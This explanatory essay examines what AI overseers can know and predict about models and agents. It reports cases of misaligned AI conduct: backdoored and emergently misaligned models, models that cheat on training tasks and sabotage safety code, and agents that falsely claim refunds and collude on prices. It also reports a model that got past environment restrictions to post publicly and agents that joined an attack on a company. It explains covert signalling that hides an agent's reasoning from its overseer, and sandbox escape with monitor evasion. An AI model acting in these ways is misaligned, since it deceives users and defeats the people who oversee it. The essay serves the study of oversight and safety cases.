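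In a large neural network, no line of code marks such a switch, and an overseer may be unable to find it. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how someone who trains a certain simple kind of network could plant a *backdoor*, a hidden way to change its answers by slightly altering the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody with realistic computing power could tell this network from an honestly trained one, even with all of its numbers and the training data. Someone who watched the dishonest trainer choose the supposedly random numbers would know about the backdoor. So an overseer with limited computing power may need the code in one case and the history of how the program was made in another.

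### Emergent misalignment

To use a model's history, an overseer must know how training on one task affects behaviour on others, and in 2025 researchers found that they knew less about this than they had thought. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all about code, in which a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

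They then asked the model questions on other subjects. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were what they called *misaligned*. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave a bored user dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

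Insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misaligned answers. The researchers changed the requests in the training data so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was just as insecure, but the trained model gave almost no misaligned answers. A plausible explanation is that training made the model more like a character who would write such replies. Someone who gives users dangerous code without telling them is much more likely to be malicious than someone who supplies it for a class.

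In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions when the marker was present, and to fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent. An overseer who tested the model without knowing about the marker would probably have passed it, though reading the training data would have revealed the marker.

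Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of real and invented results and asked how surprising they would find each one. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising. Because they rated surprise rather than probability, the survey can't show how often experts are wrong about training in general. It also covered an experiment that the team thought worth publishing, and ordinary training runs may be much easier to predict.

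Later work partly explained the effect. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Even some models with only half a billion parameters gave misaligned answers. An OpenAI team found an internal feature, associated with morally dubious characters, that became more active in misaligned models. It also restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples.

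In November 2025, Anthropic reported a case closer to ordinary development. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also sabotaged code meant for safety research in about 12 per cent of the trials that tested for this. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved far less elsewhere. This fits the explanation in terms of character, because a model that cheats with permission has no reason to see itself as dishonest.

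An overseer with the full record of Betley's training run in 2024 would probably have forecast a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise normal. With the same record today, an overseer would expect the model to misbehave in other ways too, because experiments have since shown what such training leads to. There may be more surprises of this kind. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to pursue the benevolent goals of the reformed robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the original robot's murderous goals, although no training example had shown them.

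### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues produced training data that, unlike the data behind emergent misalignment, showed a careful reader no sign that anything was wrong. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reply that contained something other than numbers in the required format, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy said "owl" 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

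They also used Betley's method to misalign a *teacher*, the model that produces the data. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its data. The *student*, the model trained on what remained, still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions, compared with under 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version of the argument follows.

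1. The teacher and student start with the same stored numbers. Training then changes the teacher's numbers by a small amount, d.
2. For any given input, this changes the teacher's output by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each stored number.
3. The student learns to imitate the teacher's output on that input. Its first training step changes its own numbers by a positive multiple of JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged.
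4. To see whether the two changes point in similar directions, multiply them together entry by entry and add up the results. This gives a positive multiple of |Jd|², which can't be negative.

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, and usually points partly towards it, whatever the input was about. If the student starts from different numbers, it has a different table and the argument no longer works. The theorem covers only one small step, so it doesn't predict how far a student will move over a whole training run. Experiments showed that the preference for owls rose as high as 60 per cent.

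An overseer who inspected the 10,000 lists would have seen all of the student's training data and had no reason to expect the student to prefer owls. To forecast that preference, the overseer would also have needed to know which model wrote the lists, what instructions it had, and whether it shared a starting point with the student. Developers now often train models on text that other models wrote, so a useful causal history of a model has to include the history of its training data.

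## How much does a short trial say about a long run?

An overseer who can't tell from a program's code or history what it will do can still try it out. Developers test every major AI system before release, but usually for much less time than the system will later run. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps in a trial and none does harm. How safe is it to let the agent take a million?

### The rule of three

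The simplest calculation assumes that every step has the same chance p of failing, whatever happened at the steps before. The chance of n clean steps in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a long clean record very unlikely, so the overseer can look for the rate at which the record would have had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and p ≈ 3/n.

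The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n clean steps, the overseer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Medical researchers use it for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. If none of 1,500 patients reacts badly to a drug, the true rate of bad reactions could still be as high as one in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

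If the agent runs for 10,000 steps without failing, we can infer that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 300 failures in a million steps. To keep the chance of any failure in a million steps below 1 per cent, the rate must be below about one in 100 million. Showing this takes about 300 million steps without a failure, which is 300 times the length of the run itself.

| Clean steps in the trial | Highest likely number of failures per million steps | Chance of at least one failure in the next million steps, at that rate |
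|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | almost 100% |
| 1 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 0.3 | 26% |
| 100 million | 0.03 | 3% |
| 300 million | 0.01 | 1% |

Even a clean trial as long as the planned run proves little. If a program runs for a million steps without failing, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is the rate at which a million steps would stay clean only 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, the next million steps would have a 95 per cent chance of including a failure.

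These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. According to the drug-safety review, the rule can make side effects nobody has seen look more common than they are. An overseer who wants a best guess could instead use Laplace's rule of succession. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the trial, the chance that the next N steps are clean after n clean steps is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). After 10,000 clean steps, the chance of a clean run of a million steps is only about 1 per cent. Even with this less cautious method, raising that chance to 99 per cent takes a trial of 99 million clean steps, about a hundred times the length of the run.

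Other evidence can improve the overseer's prediction. An overseer who has proved an invariant that rules out the failure needs no trial, and one who knows that similar programs rarely fail can start with a lower estimate of the risk.

### When the steps are not independent

The rule of three assumes that every step is a draw from the same population, so 300 million steps collected by running 30,000 copies of the agent for 10,000 steps each may not show what a longer run will do. In the program from the previous section, which prints 0 for a million steps and 1 ever after, the late steps differ from the early ones. All 30,000 copies of that program would pass, but a run of more than a million steps would be certain to fail.

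An agent's memory can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent that runs a shop wrongly notes at step 4,000 that its supplier delivers on the day of the order. It reads the note at every later step, so one mistake may lead to hundreds. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a test of agents running vending machines at several sites, points out that a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long after it makes them. Trials that end after a single sale can't show these effects.

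The overseer can deal with memory by counting whole runs instead of single steps. If 300 runs of a million steps each are all clean, the failure rate per run is below about 1 per cent. This takes the same 300 million steps as before, but the steps within a run can now depend on each other in any way. However, the overseer can't cut the runs short. If a run takes a month, the trial takes at least a month, and finishing that quickly means paying to run 300 copies at once.

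The runs must also be independent of one another and take place in the conditions the agent will later face. Copies that all run in March encounter the same prices, news and website versions, so the trial's 300 runs sampled only one set of conditions. If a supplier changes its ordering page in April, every copy may fail at once. Users can also change their behavior, and some will do so deliberately once they learn how the agent responds to them.

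How much a clean record shows also depends on how well the overseer looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, tells anyone who finds no side effects to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part, and for how long. If the overseer's checks would catch only half of an agent's failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If they would never catch a certain kind of failure, the trial sets no limit on how often it happens.

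### Extrapolating from near misses

A trial records whether a failure happened, but the overseer may also be able to measure how close the program came to one. This is the idea behind a method from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. (Erik Jones, who led this work at Anthropic, is not the Jones who studied continuous feedback loops.)

A language model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a tiny chance of complying, called the request's *elicitation probability*. For a particular harmful answer, researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives to each of the answer's tokens, without waiting for the answer to occur. Some requests in a sample have much higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest one tends to rise in a regular way as the sample grows.

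Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in requests. The highest probability should therefore be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 requests (an exponent of 2.67) and about 1 in 60 among 100,000 (an exponent of 1.78). So an overseer who had tested only 1,000 requests, none with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, could foresee that a much larger number would probably include one that sometimes works.

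Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). They plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, and extend it. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes follow one of three patterns, one of which gives a line.

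They tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

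Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that set the model's role and forecast the highest probability of the unwanted choice that any instruction would produce. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most to an overseer, where no instruction in the sample had made the unwanted choice more likely than not.

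The risk of a harmful answer also grows with the number of requests. If each of 10,000 independent requests has a one in 10,000 chance of getting one, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. The researchers found that the total risk could be high even when no single request was likely to get a harmful answer.

The forecasts went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and the later requests came from the same source as the sample. But real users who want a harmful answer adapt their requests to what the model does. The method also treats each request separately, which suits a chatbot better than an agent. For an agent, the equivalent of a request is a whole task and the environment in which it is carried out. Many different sequences of actions could end badly, so the overseer can't get the probability of a bad outcome directly from the model's token probabilities. Estimating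 it would usually require running the same long task many times.

### Estimates from a network's structure

Extrapolation can still miss a failure whose cause affected nothing in the sample. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been looking for ways to calculate the probability of a failure from the network itself.

Its early work still relied on samples. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often each of three small language models would rank a particular token first when given random text of a certain kind. They chose tokens that ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They ran each model on about 4 billion inputs to find the true rates, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

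One method, *importance sampling*, chooses inputs that are likely to produce the token and then corrects for that bias. If it makes an input 1,000 times as common as it would otherwise be, each success with that input counts as a thousandth of a success. Another method, *activation extrapolation*, records the network's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. Its main version splits each record into two parts and combines parts from different records as if the two parts were independent, which turns 65,000 records into more than 4 billion artificial ones. Both methods did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

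Importance sampling works only if the search finds an input that produces the token. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that the search often finds none for the rarest tokens, so the estimate is zero. Combining parts of records avoids the zeros but tends to overestimate, because the parts are not independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but they found the overestimates preferable when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. An overseer therefore has to decide which mistake is worse before choosing a method.

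ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* explains how knowledge of a network's structure could replace most of the samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by random sampling would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. Multiplying those estimates is valid only if the network's structure establishes that the conditions are independent. If they share a cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

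Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, managed without any samples for one simple kind of network. A *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, passes a list of numbers through several layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to every number in the result. The researchers estimate the network's average output over random inputs in three steps:

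1. Describe the inputs by their averages, their spread and the correlations between them.
2. Calculate how each layer changes this description, adding terms for any departure from a bell curve.
3. Read the average output off the description of the last layer.

If the last function outputs 1 when a number is above some threshold and 0 otherwise, the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. The researchers tested the new method on this case, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. With that much computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695. The new method had an error of less than 30 per cent at probabilities 100 times lower, around one in 570,000. It beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

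These networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs came from a known formula. In networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method also did worse than sampling. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training makes particular departures from the bell curve important, and the method can't identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply it with advice that develops alongside the network during training. Wu and colleagues also think that the method will probably need the record of training to handle trained networks. If they are right, the history of how a program was made could help an overseer calculate risks that would take too much computation to find from tests or the finished weights.

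ARC conjectures that reasoning from a network's mechanism, aided by its training record, can always match sampling. If so, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The conjecture is compatible with computational irreducibility, because an average over many inputs can be easier to find than the result of a single run, as seems true of Rule 30.

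Long runs are probably among the hardest cases to predict. In its 2025 post, ARC expected recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, to be much harder than MLPs because they use the same weights at every step and can in principle perform any computation. An agent that works from its own earlier output has the same kind of loop.

### Agents that run a shop

Such methods can't yet be used on real agents, so the direct way to learn about long runs is to carry some out. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each of these jobs is easy, but agents often got worse at them as the run went on.

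Runs of the same model ended very differently. Each model had five attempts, starting each with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer, averaged about $2,200 at the end, but its worst run ended with $476. Agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and then seldom recovered. An overseer who had watched one good run would have had little idea that the same model could fail so badly. Even five good runs would not have been enough, because by the formula behind the rule of three, five successes in a row are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent per run.

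A successor, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a year of business. In a version called the Arena, several agents compete, each with its own machine. Newer models earn much more. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, but had also falsely told customers that it had sent refunds and, in the Arena, had agreed on prices with its rivals. A forecast of its profits would not have included either behavior. *AutoVend* notes that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and describes several newer tests that also measure what agents do along the way.

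For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 do the same job in the real world, running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and once claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer. The shop lost money. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models with stricter procedures had mostly stopped the losses. The same month, the *Wall Street Journal* described a similar shop in its own newsroom, where reporters had talked the agent into giving away most of its stock. Months of trading with Anthropic's staff were a poor guide to how the agent would do in a few weeks with journalists who were trying to make the shop fail.

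Few other tests last long enough to help. The research organisation METR rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. Of its 228 tasks in January 2026, it estimated that only 31 would take eight hours or more. Even fewer take over 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements beyond that length unreliable.

### Errors that differ from run to run

A trial is a better guide to later runs when a model makes the same error every time than when its error varies. Suppose an agent should order 100 cans. One model orders 120 in every run, while another orders 80 in half of its runs and 120 in the rest. Both are always wrong by 20, so they have the same average squared error, 400. Statisticians divide this error into *bias*, the part due to being wrong on average, and *variance*, the part due to differences between runs. The first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance.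 One trial is enough to predict the first model's next order, but even a thousand trials of the second would show only that its next order is about equally likely to be 80 or 120.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this division in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal. They defined a model's *error-incoherence* on a task as the share of its error that comes from variance. On every task and frontier model they measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others.

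The measure is a share of the error, so it can rise even while a model makes fewer mistakes overall. A run may also be long because the task is hard, and that difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Still, the result is a problem for an overseer who wants to forecast an agent's behavior from its goals. Knowing those goals helps predict the agent's successes and consistent mistakes, but it helps much less with mistakes that serve no goal.

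### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. When OpenAI let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not picked up, and OpenAI paused access.

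In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which called for a public submission, although the restrictions on its working environment should have prevented this. It did so in about an hour, whereas earlier models in the same position had given up.

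The earlier models' good record was therefore weak evidence of whether they would respect a restriction when they had the persistence to get past it. If a model stops at the first obstacle, the test can't show whether it obeyed the restriction or just lacked persistence. A test shorter than an hour would probably have missed the problem in the new model too. OpenAI also found that some sequences of actions led to results nobody would have approved, even though each action looked acceptable on its own. Tests and monitors that check one action at a time are badly suited to finding such sequences.

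OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model.

Tests of single agents also give little warning of what groups will do. In the same month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in an attack on another company, Hugging Face, when they were supposed to be working separately in a security test.

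Before restoring limited access to the long-running model, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews a run as a whole and can pause it. OpenAI had also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and it trained the new model to remember them better. That finding is direct evidence against treating the steps of a run as independent, because a model that is forgetting its instructions may be more likely to break them late in a run than early on.

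OpenAI then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The replays were inexact because the model's actions are partly random and OpenAI couldn't fully reconstruct the surroundings. They also covered only problems OpenAI already knew about.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should start with limited use, watch closely and be ready to stop. This approach worked here because the failures appeared early, people noticed them, and the damage was small. It would work less well for a failure that is very rare or can't be undone. OpenAI reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it doesn't say how many runs that covers. Without that number, nobody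 outside the company can calculate even the simple 3/n limit, so this record can be only weak evidence in a *safety case*, a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to use.

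## What must an overseer know for its oversight to be adequate?

An overseer can rarely forecast a long run in full, so a workable standard of oversight has to require less. Paul Christiano wants the overseer to know whatever the program knows about its own actions. Safety engineers more often require a justified limit on the probability of serious harm. It may also be enough to forecast as far as the next check, provided the overseer can still correct any problems then. Oversight of the same program can be adequate by one of these standards and inadequate by another.

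### Knowing what the program knows

One of Christiano's examples is an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. Suppose its developers train it on an overseer's ratings, and it has to choose between two patches, P and Q. The overseer rates P 8 out of 10 and Q 6. But the agent has read a server log that the overseer hasn't seen, and the log shows that P would let attackers in, so P deserves only a 2. If training has taught the agent to seek high ratings, it will install P anyway.

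In *Adequate oversight* (2016), Christiano considered what an overseer needs in order to prevent this. In the simplest model, the overseer only has to know everything the agent knows. An overseer who has read the log gives P a rating of 2, and the agent installs Q.

It does no harm if the overseer knows more than the agent. Suppose Q is worth 2 if it conflicts with other software and 10 if it doesn't, and only the overseer knows which. The agent thinks the two cases equally likely, so it expects a rating of 6, which is also what it expects Q to be worth. In symbols, let U be the true value of an action, A what the agent knows and B what the overseer knows. The overseer's rating is E[U | B], the value it expects the action to have. If B includes everything in A, the rating that the agent expects is

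E[ E[U | B] | A ] = E[U | A],

which is the value the agent itself expects. An agent that seeks the highest rating will therefore choose the action it believes to be best. The equation holds however little the two of them can foresee, because it compares their knowledge and doesn't require either to know much.

### Arguments the overseer has not thought of

The equation treats the overseer and the agent as ideal reasoners, who have already drawn every conclusion that follows from their facts. Suppose instead that their reasoning is limited, but both have read all the server's code and every log. After a long search, the agent works out that patch P would let attackers in. The overseer has all the agent's facts but hasn't found that argument, so it still rates P at 8. The agent might also find an argument that is wrong but that the overseer can't refute.

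Christiano's term *informed oversight* means that the overseer can work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. He saw no particular reason to think that rewarding an agent for convincing the overseer would lead to the right behaviour, so letting the agent explain itself is not an obvious solution.

More computing power may not help either. An agent asked for an original picture could copy an obscure one. It needs to know only that picture, while the overseer may have to search every picture ever made. Similarly, an agent asked for a random number could put 111 in front of some random digits as a secret signal, then scramble the result by a method that is easy to apply but practically impossible to undo. The output would look like any other random number, even to an overseer with a much faster computer. To notice the 111, the overseer would have to follow the agent's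 reasoning, which requires understanding how the agent represents such things internally. Developers could instead make the agent prove that it chose the number at random, but this wouldn't work for most other tasks.

In online discussions in 2019, the researcher Wei Dai questioned whether this was a separate problem. He asked whether overseers wouldn't also face unforeseen consequences when they made the decisions themselves. Christiano replied that people who make a sophisticated decision themselves understand why it works. He made exceptions for people who hit on a good action by luck or find one with a very powerful search, and he thought such searches were dangerous for the same reason.

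Another participant compared the overseer to a politician dealing with a lobbyist. Wei Dai objected that a lobbyist has more information and time than the politician, whereas in Christiano's plan the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. The plan gives a human overseer the help of many copies of an AI system that people already trust. Wei Dai's objection to the analogy is a good one, but as Christiano had written, an overseer can observe everything the agent observes and still not understand everything the agent understands. Training may have tried far more possibilities than the overseer can review, and it stores the resulting numbers without recording the reasons for them.

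Wei Dai also asked whether training the agent on examples of good behaviour instead of ratings would remove the problem. Christiano thought that the overseer would then no longer need informed oversight to tell the agent what to aim for, but would still need it to make sure that the trained system didn't reason its way to something unacceptable in an unusual situation.

Christiano said that an overseer must find out which facts a model "knows", which requires less than fully understanding the model. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. A line that predicts house prices from floor area probably contains nothing that a person with the same data doesn't know, so the person can oversee it without repeating the arithmetic. But nobody has a method for listing what a large language model "knows", so even this smaller task may be far out of reach.

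### Ascription universality

"Everything the program knows" is vague, because a program's memory holds numbers, and people have to decide what beliefs those numbers amount to. Christiano's 2019 definition deals with this by bringing in a judge. Let X be something the judge wants to estimate, such as the number of intrusions next month. Let a be the overseer's estimate of X, and let c be an estimate that someone attributes to the program. One way to write the condition is

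E[X | a, c] = a,

where E is what the judge expects after hearing both. In words, a judge who has heard the overseer's estimate would adopt it, and would learn nothing more from the program's. If this holds for every X, the overseer *epistemically dominates* the program. An overseer is *ascription universal* if it dominates every program it might oversee, on every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to that program.

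Suppose the overseer expects 2 intrusions, but the program's internal numbers, read in a sensible way, indicate 30. If the judge would then raise the estimate, the overseer has missed something. The condition holds if the judge would stay at 2 because the overseer has already examined the program's reasons and found a mistake in them. The overseer can reject the program's estimate, but it must have taken account of whatever the program has learned. Christiano tested the idea on four kinds of program and worried most about opaque ones that work for no reason anyone can state.

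The definition depends on the judge's point of view. If the judge believes whatever the overseer says, even an ignorant overseer meets the definition. It also depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". Someone with a sufficiently elaborate codebook could read tomorrow's share prices off a thermometer, but the knowledge would be in the codebook.

Somebody always has to decide whether to trust an overseer, and that person can only use their own judgement. Christiano's condition describes what a careful person would want to be true before deferring to an overseer. It is less useful for settling a dispute between a company and a regulator who judge the evidence differently, because each may apply the condition correctly and get a different result.

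### Effects that neither side can foresee

This standard is much easier to meet in a chaotic world because it compares the overseer with the program. Take the logistic map at r = 4, where errors double at each step on average. Suppose the overseer's measurement of the starting population is accurate to within a millionth, and the program's is ten thousand times more precise, accurate to within 10⁻¹⁰. By the horizon formula, the overseer can forecast about 20 steps ahead and the program about 33.

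The overseer and the program can both forecast the population for the first 20 steps. From step 20 to step 33, only the program can, so the overseer falls short of the standard. After that, both can rely only on the long-run statistics, which give a 20.5 per cent chance of a value above 0.9, so a judge who has heard the overseer's figure learns nothing more from the program's. An overseer who could also forecast those 13 steps would therefore meet the standard for a run of a million steps, despite being unable to predict step 40.

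The same reasoning applies to the untraceable effects that cause worries about cluelessness, because if the agent can't tell where those effects lead, it can't use them against anyone.

The program may, however, know something about the distant future from its own plans rather than from measurement. If it can adjust the population at every step, it can plan to have the value above 0.9 at step 1,000 and succeed. The program can foresee that outcome despite the chaos, so the standard requires the overseer to know about it too.

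A more serious weakness is that the overseer can meet this standard and still miss a disaster, as long as the program didn't predict it either. In the late 1920s, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons as a safe coolant for refrigerators. Nobody knew that these gases could destroy the ozone layer until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered this in 1974. If a program had proposed the gases in 1928 and its overseer had known everything the program knew, the oversight would have met Christiano's standard.

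Defenders can say that the standard is meant only to stop a program from using knowledge its overseer lacks, and that people made the mistake with refrigerators without any help from AI. This seems right about the standard's purpose. But an agent may act faster than people and in many more places at once, so ignorance it shares with its overseer could lead to more damage before anyone noticed. An overseer who cares about the damage itself needs further protection.

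### Predicting what a person would decide

Even a well-informed overseer has limited time, and an agent may make thousands of decisions a day. Christiano proposed putting the *human in the counterfactual loop*. For each decision, the agent predicts what a person would say if asked, and acts on that prediction. In a small, randomly chosen share of cases, it also asks the person. The developers use those answers to check the predictions and to train the agent further.

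Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and a person reviews 1 per cent of them. If the person agrees with the prediction in all 100 reviews, the 3/n bound still allows disagreement in up to 3 per cent of cases, or about 300 decisions. That may be acceptable for routine matters, since the person does only a hundredth of the work. The reviews could also catch repeated misconduct, since an agent that misbehaved 69 times would have about an even chance of being reviewed at least once. But an agent that needed to misbehave only once would have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding review. The developers therefore have to recognise the most dangerous decisions beforehand and send every one to a real person.

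Predicting the person's approval instead of asking for it saves their attention but doesn't add to their knowledge. If the person would have approved patch P, even a perfect predictor would predict approval. A program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted approval may therefore find exactly those plans whose faults the person would overlook. The system could instead predict what the person would decide after a month of study with expert assistants. That judgement would be better informed, but someone would occasionally have to do the month of study to check the predictions.

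### A limit on the probability of harm

The overseer can set aside what information the program holds and ask how likely the run is to cause serious harm. Developers normally answer this question in a safety case, which the UK AI Safety Institute defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Anthropic, which published outlines of safety cases in 2024, uses this definition and thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. The argument should be clear enough for others to check and should ideally set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

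The definition names an application and an environment, so a safety case for an agent that runs a shop among friendly staff would not cover the same agent among journalists trying to trick it. The requirement can also apply before release. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and development includes training.

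Suppose a developer argues that a training run will cause serious harm only if three things all happen: the model tries to break out of its sandbox, the sandbox fails, and the monitor misses it. The evidence supports upper limits of 10 per cent, 1 per cent and 5 per cent. If the three are independent, the limit for the whole run is

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

To support the same figure of one in 20,000 per run from clean runs alone, the developer would need about 60,000 of them. But a model clever enough to defeat the sandbox may also be good at deceiving the monitor. If the developer knows nothing about how the failures are related, the evidence supports only the smallest of the three limits, 1 per cent. Over 100 runs, a risk of one in 20,000 per run becomes about half a per cent, while a risk of 1 per cent becomes 63 per cent. Much of the work in a good safety case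 therefore goes into showing that the safeguards don't all fail for the same reason.

The argument may also be wrong. In 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when an argument yields a very small risk, most of the real risk may come from the chance of a flaw in the argument. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the developer has made a serious mistake, and the risk in that case is 5 per cent, this possibility alone adds a risk of one in 2,000, which is ten times the figure in the safety case.

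An overseer can meet this standard without having the knowledge stored in the program. If a program runs on a computer with no outside connections and nobody reads its output, it is very unlikely to harm anyone, even if it holds knowledge that no overseer could extract. But a program this isolated is also useless, and as developers give a program more access, they rely less on isolation and more on evidence about what it will do. The overseer's ignorance then starts to matter again.

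### OpenAI's position on training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI said that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new and complex behaviour.

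The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the first guidelines. Developers should clean up training tasks so that cheating doesn't earn a reward, and penalise models that exploit a test. They should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels of recognition that would block the run. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, or it might learn to hide its intentions there. Developers should let earlier versions of the model from the same run attack the sandbox to find its weaknesses, and should keep unalterable records of what agents do. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

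By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review for a model to move from research to use by staff and then to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also concluded that developers should train the most advanced models without live internet access. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI no longer thought a sandbox alone could contain a very capable model, so it combines sandboxes with monitoring, training in good behaviour and limits on access.

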